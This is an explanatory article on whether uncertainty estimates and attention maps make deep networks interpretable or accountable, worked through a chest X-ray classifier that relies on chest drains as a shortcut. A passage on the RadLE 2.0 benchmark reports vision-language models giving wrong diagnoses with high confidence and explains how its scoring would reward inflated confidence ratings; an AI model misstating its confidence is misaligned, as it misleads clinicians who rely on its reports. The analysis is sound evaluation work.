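# Do uncertainty estimates and attention maps make deep networks interpretable or accountable?

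## What uncertainty estimates, attention maps and accountability are

Deep networks are computer models that turn an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, and a person cannot learn from reading them why a particular scan got a particular answer. Developers who want a hospital or a regulator to accept such a model therefore often supply an uncertainty estimate or an attention map with the answer. An uncertainty estimate is a number or set that indicates how far the answer may be wrong. An attention map is a picture of how the network weighted the parts of an image as it combined them. Developers call the model interpretable, transparent or accountable because of these additions.

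Such descriptions tend to mix several ideas. In *Safe AI for health and beyond*, Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues (2023) planned a hospital system that updates its model as new patients arrive. They wanted its workings to be transparent to enable accountability, and then explained transparency in terms of interpretability and uncertainty. A system can have one of these four properties without the others.

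### One film through a classifier

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist looks on the X-ray for the thin line where the lung's edge has come away from the chest wall, and for the dark, empty band outside it. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is plainly visible on later X-rays.

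A hypothetical classifier takes in a chest film and gives a probability of pneumothorax. It was trained on films from a hospital archive, where many of the patients with pneumothorax already had a drain, a problem that also occurs in real training data.

Suppose the network is a vision transformer, the design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for classifying images. The network first cuts the film into square patches. An image of height h and width w gives m = hw/p² patches of side p (notation from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so a film of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. The network flattens each patch into a list of pixel values (256 in a greyscale film), converts the list into a vector, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also includes an extra vector,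 the summary token, which corresponds to no part of the film.

These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every vector a weighted mixture of information from the whole set, with weights the network computes afresh for each film. After the last layer, the network converts the summary token alone into a score, and the score into a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.93 for this film.

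The number could have come from the lung's edge or from the drain. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the model should detect. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, such as pen marks beside skin lesions. The classic evidence for the drain as a shortcut comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. They measured AUC, the chance that a random film with the disease scores higher than a random film without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for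 pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which are the dangerous ones because nobody has treated them yet.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, strengthened the effect by building training sets in which drains and disease mostly occurred together. On test films that followed this pattern, a standard network reached an AUC of 0.995. On films that broke it (disease without a drain, or a drain without disease), the AUC fell to 0.23, meaning that patients with a collapsed lung usually scored below patients without one. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a smaller gap in a model pre-trained on medical images and text, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still saw signs of the shortcut in how the model's confidence rose from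 layer to layer, although some of their drain labels were wrong.

### What the number means

The 0.93 and the remaining 0.07 for "no pneumothorax" make up the model's predictive distribution, the probabilities it assigns to all possible answers for one input. This distribution is already a simple uncertainty estimate. Whether to believe it depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 93 in 100 films that score 0.93 show pneumothorax.

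Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source into aleatoric and epistemic. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as coming from noise in the data or from overlap between the classes. It is high for a blurred chest X-ray with a very small pneumothorax, over which experienced radiologists would disagree, and more training X-rays of the same quality would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge and should shrink with more training data. It is high for an X-ray of a newborn if every training X-ray showed an adult. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks separately on the same task (an ensemble) and measuring how much their answers differ.

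The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that further measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks call irreducible. For example, a CT scan of the same chest might settle what a blurred film left open. Epistemic uncertainty has a deeper problem because its definitions conflict. *Position* (2025), a critique of the whole scheme, shows this with a puzzle that can be adapted to the chest film. Suppose the evidence has left only two candidate models, one certain of pneumothorax and one certain of its absence. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible. A third definition ties it to how well the training data support the prediction. Readers therefore cannot tell what a reported "epistemic uncertainty"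 measures unless the developer gives the formula.

### What the picture shows

An attention weight is the share of information that a patch, or the summary token, takes from a given patch at a given layer. To draw an attention map, a developer might take the summary token's weights from the last layer, arrange the 196 values in their 14-by-14 grid, stretch the grid to the size of the film and colour it. If the weights were equal, each patch would have about half a percent. In practice some patches have far more, and the viewer sees warm colours over part of the grey chest image, such as the upper right lung.

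A heatmap colours the parts of an image by their supposed importance to a prediction. Attention maps are one kind, and Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, produces another. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* describes Grad-CAM as weighting the network's internal feature maps by the gradients of the chosen class. These gradients measure how strongly the score for a class such as "pneumothorax" responds to small changes in each feature map. Attention maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps can look alike despite being calculated differently, so a viewer cannot tell them apart from the colours alone.

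### Words that authors use in different senses

Interpretability is roughly the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from input to output, and transparency is roughly a system's openness to inspection. Researchers disagree on more precise definitions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that interpretability had no formal technical meaning. He treated transparency as one part of it, meaning an understanding of the mechanism, whether by following the whole calculation by hand, making sense of each component, or knowing how the training procedure behaves. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, use transparency to mean disclosing enough about a system (its design, its known failures, its performance in different groups of patients) for outsiders to scrutinise and govern it.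 A model could fully meet this second standard even if nobody understood its mechanism.

Zhong (2026), writing in *GFGE* ten years after Lipton, still finds the terminology inconsistent. Practitioners also disagree. Of the fifteen interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated interpretability and explainability as interchangeable and the other eight did not. So the claim "our model is interpretable" has no settled meaning until the developer defines "interpretable".

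An explanation is an account of what in the input or the model produced a given output. Some researchers use the term more broadly. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration list confidence ratings among the forms an explanation can take, and Innani and colleagues include calibrated probabilities. Under the narrower definition, a value of 0.93 is not an explanation, because it doesn't show what in the input or the model produced it.

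Accountability is an arrangement among people in which an identifiable party must answer for a decision and records allow others to examine and correct it. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, define it as an obligation of "models and their developers". Only the developers can carry that obligation, because a review board cannot call a network to answer for a decision or require it to correct one.

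### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The most useful distinction in judging heatmaps is between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, adopted the distinction from earlier work and argued that researchers must stop conflating the two.

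Suppose the chest classifier's score depends on the tube. A heatmap that highlights the tube is then faithful, but a radiologist would find it implausible because the tube is not a sign of disease. Lago and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a map highlights patient information in the background of an image and so correctly exposes a flawed classifier. If the heatmap instead highlights the lung's edge, the radiologist would find it plausible, but it would be unfaithful because the score still depends on the tube. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst one when an explanation has legal consequences.

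It can also arise without any intent to mislead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing, regardless of what evidence the model used. On chest films, the tip of a drain often lies in the pocket of air that a radiologist would look for, so a coarse highlight there could mean that the model used either the drain or the air.

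Authors do treat one property as if it were the other. The melanoma study *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* presents heatmaps as letting users "see through the eyes" of the model. It shows heatmaps for one benign and one malignant lesion per network. It observes that the best network's maps seem to follow the lesion's border, as a dermatologist would, and treats this as evidence that the model is reliable. This comparison, based on two images, supports only the plausibility of the maps.

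Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also warn against classing methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and it is more sensible to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

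### Four questions inside one claim

A claim of transparency can be an answer to any of four questions.

| Question | What bears on it | For the film that scored 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the output to be wrong? | An uncertainty estimate, checked for calibration | Do about 93 in 100 such films show pneumothorax, with and without drains? |
| What produced it? | A faithful explanation | Does the score fall if someone edits the tube out of the image? |
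| Can a person use that knowledge? | An experiment with users | Do radiologists catch more untreated cases with the map than without it? |
| Who must answer for the result? | A named party, records, a route for challenge | If a doctor places a needless drain, who reviews the case, and from what records? |

A network can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, at a hospital where pneumothorax appears in three in four films with a drain and one in four films without, a program that detects only the drain and outputs 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly is perfectly calibrated, though it has learned nothing about the lung. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training pushes networks in this direction because it fits each group of films to that group's own rate of disease. When they tested one such classifier on films balanced between the groups, it was overconfident on films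 with a drain and underconfident on films without one.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words whenever it is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. Answerability, in turn, does not depend on whether anyone understands the model. A hospital can log every score and name a physician responsible for a model that nobody understands, and it can use a simple scoring sheet without making anyone answerable for it.

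Some published claims confuse what uncertainty estimates and heatmaps show. The review *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* lists both as tools that help clinicians see which image regions influenced the output, but a single probability for a whole image can't identify those regions.

### Two positions, and an order of checking

Supporters hold that these outputs help people scrutinize a model. Bektaş and Gönen put most of their trust in models with simpler or more constrained designs, but they count attention as one way to show what a deep network relies on. They also hold that accountability requires uncertainty estimates, because a medical decision often depends on how certain a risk score is. Bhatt and colleagues treat uncertainty as a form of transparency. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues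 (2025) argue that explanations are also useful in practice. Developers can use them to discard a clinically implausible model before an expensive trial, and a clinician who notices something odd, such as a map that highlights the tube, can report a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

Sceptics reply that a probability describes the output and an attention map describes the network's internal connections, but neither explains why the network produced its output. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that knowing which parts of an input a network attends to does not show how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin proposes building models that people can follow in the first place.

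The two sides agree on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues concede that when a map highlights part of an image, nobody knows whether the model recognised there what the doctor recognises. The two sides still disagree about whether such partial evidence improves oversight or creates false confidence. The sceptics have the stronger case when the evidence is a single patient's film. But if the maps are faithful, someone who reviews several hundred and repeatedly finds the tube highlighted has evidence that the model relies on it.

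That proviso affects the order in which to check a claim. Lago and colleagues recommend testing first whether a heatmap stays stable under small changes to the image, then whether it is plausible, then whether it is faithful, and finally whether it is useful to clinicians, because their time is expensive. This order suits a developer choosing a display better than it suits an auditor. A faithful map of a classifier that relies on tubes would fail the plausibility test, and the team might then drop the map and keep the classifier.

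When judging the model, it is better to start by identifying which of the four questions the claim is meant to answer. If the claim is about error, the next step is to measure calibration separately on films with and without drains. If it is about what produced the output, the next steps are to test stability, then faithfulness, and then agreement with the regions doctors would mark. Experiments with clinicians come after these tests. A hospital can name the person responsible for the result and start keeping records without waiting for any of this, before it first uses the classifier.

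## Computing an uncertainty estimate and checking it

The chest classifier's 0.93 came from a single pass through a single network. To improve on such a number, developers can rescale it, repeat the calculation with small variations, train the network to report how reliable the number is, or replace it with a set of possible answers. If the model writes text, they can also prompt it to state its confidence. Every method needs labelled films for tuning or checking, and many of the problems arise when those films differ from the ones a hospital later takes.

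### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, the predicted probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and a gap of 2.59 gives 0.93. The formula does not guarantee that a prediction with a probability of 0.93 has a 93% chance of being right. Training can keep widening the gap even after the network classifies nearly all its training films correctly, which leaves many networks overconfident.

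Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides every logit by one constant, the temperature T, so that p = softmax(z/T). The developer fits T on labelled films held out of training, choosing the value that gives the correct answers the highest likelihood. A T of 2 would lower the 0.93 to 0.78, and a T of 0.8 would raise it to 0.96. The predicted class never changes, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

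The method takes very little computation because it fits a single number and doesn't change the network. But it applies the same correction to every film. A classifier like the one Kina and Petersen tested, which is overconfident on films with a drain and underconfident on films without one, needs a T above 1 for the first group and below 1 for the second.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

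Many networks train with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their units at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, and get 30 slightly different probabilities. They use the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty estimate.

This method needs no extra training, but each film must go through the network 30 times instead of once, and the network must have dropout layers. The method also assumes that the randomly thinned networks resemble the range of models that would fit the training data about equally well. That is a strong assumption, because the spread of their outputs depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chose.

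Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, use two scores to summarise repeated predictions. The variation ratio is the share of runs that disagree with the most common answer, so it is 0.2 if 24 of 30 runs favour pneumothorax. Predictive entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each class's probability averaged over the runs. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.25 when one class averages 0.93 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when both average 0.5.

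A deep ensemble replaces the thinned copies with separately trained networks, often five, that start from different random values. Suppose five networks give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.76. Their average is 0.93, the same as if all five had given 0.93, but the low outlier is a sign that the answer depends partly on random differences in training. Five networks require five times as much training as one, and each film needs five passes. Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes, but five networks trained on the same archive may all learn to detect the drain, and they will then agree because they share that mistake.

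Researchers disagree about how much the extra computing helps. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image classification tasks, four of them medical, and found that ensembling improved calibration regardless of which other correction they applied. They recommend calibrating each network before averaging. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) used single networks in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* because earlier comparisons had found no consistent advantage for the more elaborate methods. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure, because one of those comparisons measured how well the methods detected wrong predictions, not calibration.

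### Evidential networks

Evidential networks and distance-based designs both aim to provide a measure of spread in one pass. Distance-based designs measure how far an input lies from the training examples. An evidential network outputs a positive number α for each class instead of a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Dividing one α by the total gives the predicted probability for that class, and a larger total makes the distribution cluster more tightly around that prediction. Outputs of (9.3, 0.7) and (93, 7) both give pneumothorax a probability of 0.93, but the standard deviation is about 0.08 for the first pair and 0.025 for the second.

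Mena and colleagues adapted the idea to purchased models whose workings the buyer cannot inspect. A small additional network reads the same input and outputs one number, β. Multiplying the purchased model's probabilities by β gives the α values, so the average prediction is unchanged and β controls only the spread. The training labels don't include a correct value for β, and β grows without limit unless the training objective includes a penalty. The penalty therefore helps set the scale of the uncertainty, although Mena and colleagues report that reasonable penalties gave similar results.

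In a test on a text classifier that judged sentiment in subject areas it wasn't trained on, the method's uncertainty estimates correlated strongly with mistakes. A hospital could build the same add-on for a closed X-ray product, but it would have to test it on its own films, because success with text is weak evidence about images.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

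ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model labels 100 films with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, and labels another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Each bin holds half the films, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the model had got 70 of the films rated 0.6 right, both gaps would be 0.1 and the ECE would be 0.10. Putting all 200 films in one bin would then give an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, and an ECE of zero, because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Roschewitz and colleagues call binning a major limitation of ECE and add that it makes the measure sensitive to small test sets. They point to the Brier score, which uses no bins, as an alternative. For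 a yes/no question, it is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

A program can be perfectly calibrated without using the film. If 6% of a hospital's films show pneumothorax, a program that assigns every film a 6% probability has an ECE of zero. Its AUC is 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish films with pneumothorax from those without.

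This useless program is a good baseline for real models. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a standard DenseNet-121 network on chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested it on 1,816 films from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), where the prevalence of pneumothorax was 5.9%. The network's Brier score for pneumothorax was 0.057. Reporting 5.9% for every film would have scored 0.059 × 0.941, or about 0.056, which is slightly better. Yet the network's AUC was 0.810, so it ranked patients far better than a constant could. A developer could make the network look either useless or good by reporting only one of these measures.

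### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the true one. This frequency is called coverage. In the split version, the developer sets aside labelled films not used in training. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), which is about predicting deaths from hospital records, uses a common rule that scores each answer as one minus the probability the model gave it, so less probable answers score higher.

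With 99 calibration films and a target of 90%, the developer computes the score of the true answer for each film, sorts the scores, and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new film, the set includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new film comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With the threshold at the 90th position, the score is no higher than the threshold in 90 of those places, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the true answer.

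Suppose the threshold is 0.60, so any answer with a probability of at least 0.40 is included in the set. The film that scored 0.93 receives the set {pneumothorax}, and a film that scored 0.55 receives both answers. A better classifier, right on at least 90 of the 99 calibration films, has a threshold below 0.5. If the threshold is 0.30, the film that scored 0.55 receives an empty set because neither answer reaches the required probability of 0.70.

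The method needs no retraining, and the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration films and the new film would not change their joint probabilities. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration films, a particular hospital's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the target for this kind of reason.

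A more serious problem is that the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 95% of patients are adults whose sets contain the truth 92% of the time, and 5% are newborns whose sets contain it 52% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90. The hospital has met its target, but the sets for newborns are wrong almost half the time. Mehrtens and colleagues give a similar example with white and black patients in dermatology.

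Coverage can also be low for sick patients as a group. If 6% of films show a pneumothorax, a program that returns {no pneumothorax} for every film achieves 94% coverage but misses every patient with the disease. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in skin images with seven diagnoses. Coverage was above the target for harmless moles, the most common class, and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

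Developers can compute a separate threshold for each group. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of methods for brain-network data, recommends this for vulnerable minorities and unusual patients. For the chest classifier, developers would calibrate separately on films with and without drains, and someone would first have to label the films for drains. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration films in a group, and with exactly nine the threshold is the largest score. Stable coverage takes many more, and combinations such as newborns without a drain soon have too few films. Mehrtens and colleagues also mention a debate about whether that much data would be better used to train the classifier.

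Mehrtens and colleagues show that, on yes/no questions, a model can reach 90% coverage with 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong single answers and 10% sets containing both answers. It can also reach 90% coverage with 90% sets containing both answers and 10% wrong single answers, in which case every single answer it gives is wrong. A doctor who sees {pneumothorax} on a screen that lists 90% coverage therefore cannot conclude that this answer has a 90% chance of being right.

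### Passing uncertain films to a person

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty estimate for a film is below a threshold, and it passes the other films to a radiologist. Mena and colleagues base this on the principle that giving no answer is better than giving one that is likely to do harm.

An accuracy-coverage curve shows what different thresholds achieve. It plots accuracy on the films the model answers against coverage, which here means the share of films it answers. In the first ECE example, the model gets 140 of the 200 films right if it answers them all, so accuracy is 70% at 100% coverage. If it passes the 100 films rated 0.6 to radiologists, coverage drops to 50% and accuracy rises to 80%. Passing films on at random would leave the curve flat at about 70%. A perfect uncertainty estimate would pass on all 60 mistakes first and reach 100% accuracy at 70%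 coverage. A hospital should read the curve at the coverage its radiologists' time allows. If they can read only a fifth of the films, the model has to answer the other 80%, so high accuracy at 10% coverage doesn't help.

Only the order of the films affects this curve. Temperature scaling keeps that order in a two-class model, so it can improve the ECE without changing the curve. The program that reports 6% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates give no basis for choosing which films to pass on.

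Selective prediction cannot catch confident errors. If the chest classifier has learned to detect collapsed lungs from the drain used to treat them, it may give an untreated patient with a collapsed lung a score of 0.03. That score counts as a clear negative, so the radiologist never receives the film.

Reports of such systems often omit the figures needed to judge them. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises work in which X-ray models abstain on individual findings when entropy exceeds a limit, and errors fall by up to a third. That reduction is hard to interpret without the share of findings on which the models abstained, since abstaining on a random third of cases would also cut errors by about a third. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system with an added reliability signal, presented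 at the Radiological Society of North America's conference. The system's sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct, but neither figure measures how well the signal separates correct readings from incorrect ones.

Some researchers have used conformal prediction for this, keeping only the films whose prediction set has one member. Mehrtens and colleagues reject this because the method does not control accuracy among those films. They recommend using calibration data to choose a confidence cut-off above which accuracy reaches a stated level with a chosen probability. This can require a lot of data, because fewer calibration images remain above the cut-off as it rises, and beyond some point the accuracy that the developer can guarantee starts to fall.

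### When the hospital or the scanner changes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted at one hospital works at another. They trained two networks on 191,027 Stanford films to detect both pneumothorax and pleural effusion, which is excess fluid around the lung. They then fitted T on 202 more films and applied it unchanged in Boston. Every fitted T was below 1, so scaling made the networks more confident.

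| Network and condition | ECE in Boston, before and after scaling | Average confidence when wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.833, 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.702, 0.741 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases, but any T below 1 would have this effect because it raises every confidence without changing any diagnosis. The lack of a reliable improvement in ECE to offset this rise is more informative. The pneumothorax temperatures are also based on little data, since at the reported prevalence of 3.5% only about seven of the 202 films showed the condition.

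The move from Stanford to Boston affected calibration unpredictably. Before any scaling, ResNet-50's ECE improved from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax but worsened from 0.100 to 0.181 for pleural effusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement was luck, because pneumothorax was more common in Boston and this offset the network's underconfidence. The difference could not be predicted from ResNet-50's AUC, which fell by almost the same amount for both conditions, from 0.914 to 0.836 for pneumothorax and from 0.932 to 0.855 for effusion.

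Results on familiar data are also a poor guide to choosing a calibration method for data from elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on each of eight models that combine images and text, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. Overall, the first ranking only weakly predicted the second. On retinal photographs, the two rankings were weakly or negatively correlated for most of the models.

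Roschewitz and colleagues offer more practical help, based on tests that included mammograms from different scanners, chest films from the same two collections that Zhang and colleagues used, retinal photographs from different places, and tissue slides with different staining. Networks adapted from large pre-trained models stayed better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set helped most. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on familiar ones, and adding unrelated images made this trade-off worse for ensembles. A developer who expects the scanner to change may therefore have to accept a worse ECE in the test report.

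Conformal guarantees fail under the same conditions. Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on tissue slides from three clinics, and coverage missed the target on slides from two others. Coverage also missed the target when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour images. So a hospital that calibrates the chest classifier on films from its wards and then uses it in the emergency department could lose the guarantee, even with the same scanner. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

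Coverage can fall steeply in a new population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease that used patient records and no images, it fell from 0.97 to 0.22, against a target of 0.90. One of the models still gave a single definite answer for every patient, and with coverage of about 0.24, roughly three quarters of those answers were wrong. The study sensibly recommends monitoring coverage as an alarm, but a hospital can compute coverage only after it learns the true diagnoses, so it would have to keep having experts label a sample of its own cases.

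The review of brain-network methods proposes weighted conformal prediction as a partial remedy. This method gives a calibration scan more weight if similar scans are more common at the new site than at the old one. The weights can correct for a different mix of scanners or patients, but only if the developer can estimate how the mix differs and similar scans still indicate the same diagnosis.

### Confidence that a model states itself

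Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. A user can ask for a diagnosis together with a confidence rating, in words or on a scale. This adds one line of output and works with closed commercial models. It also has the weakest foundation of all these methods, because the rating is just more generated text, and no formula connects it to the probabilities inside the model. Only a test can show whether answers rated "very confident" are more likely to be right.

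The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has built such a test for radiology. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced a first version in September 2025 and measured accuracy on 50 deliberately difficult cases. An update that November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), reported accuracy of 83% for radiologists, 45% for trainees and 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best earlier model had reached 30%.

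RadLE 2.0 followed in July 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models, and it also tests how well models assess their own answers. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model either rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 4 or says "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model as of mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The lab adds new models on a rolling basis and has announced a full scientific paper.

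Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing cases over to a specialist. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab's researchers concluded that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

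The combined score mixes knowledge with self-assessment. If a fully confident answer earns 10 points when right and loses 10 when wrong, and declining a case scores 0, a reader who gets 150 cases right and 50 wrong with full confidence scores 1,000. A reader who gets 100 right with full confidence and declines the other 100 gets the same score. These readers would perform very differently in a hospital, but only the breakdown of their answers shows the difference.

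The scoring rule may also discourage honest ratings. If gains and losses match at every level of the scale, as they do for high confidence, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of s × (2p − 1) on an answer worth s. When p is above one half, this is positive and grows with s, so the best strategy is to claim full confidence at 51% and decline at 49%. A model trained to maximise the score would never use the middle of the scale. The Brier score avoids this because a model gets its best expected result by reporting its actual probability of being right. A hospital would find it more useful to have a table, drawn from its own cases, of how often each model was right at each level from 0 to 4.

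## Whether a model can report why it is uncertain

An uncertainty estimate comes closest to giving a reason when the developer splits it into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, because the two call for different actions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) suggests that a clinic could retake an image with high aleatoric uncertainty, for instance if the patient moved, and send one with high epistemic uncertainty to an expert. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expert cannot classify something the image doesn't show. If the split is wrong, a patient may have a second X-ray that cannot help, or wait while a radiologist tries to read a blurred image.

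### The entropy formulas

The usual split needs several predictions for the same film, either from an ensemble or from repeated runs of one network with dropout. It uses the same entropy as before, but with logarithms to base 2, so the unit is bits. For a yes/no question with probability p, that is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. If M ensemble members give the probabilities p_1 to p_M, with average p̄, then

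total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and the epistemic part is the extra uncertainty from their disagreement. Statisticians call the epistemic part mutual information, the amount by which uncertainty would fall, on average, if someone knew which member to use.

| Probabilities of pneumothorax | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
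|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.03, 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in both of the top two rows, so a screen that showed only the average would look the same for both films. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts distinguishes them. When both members predict 0.5, their predictions agree and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. When they predict 0.99 and 0.01, each prediction is nearly certain but the two conflict, so about 0.92 of the 1 bit is epistemic.

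The five-member row is the deep ensemble discussed above. Disagreement among its members contributes only 0.07 bits, less than a fifth of the total, despite the outlier of 0.76.

The last row is more worrying. Two ensemble members that both rely on the chest drain might give these scores to a patient with an untreated collapsed lung. Because they make the same mistake, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero.

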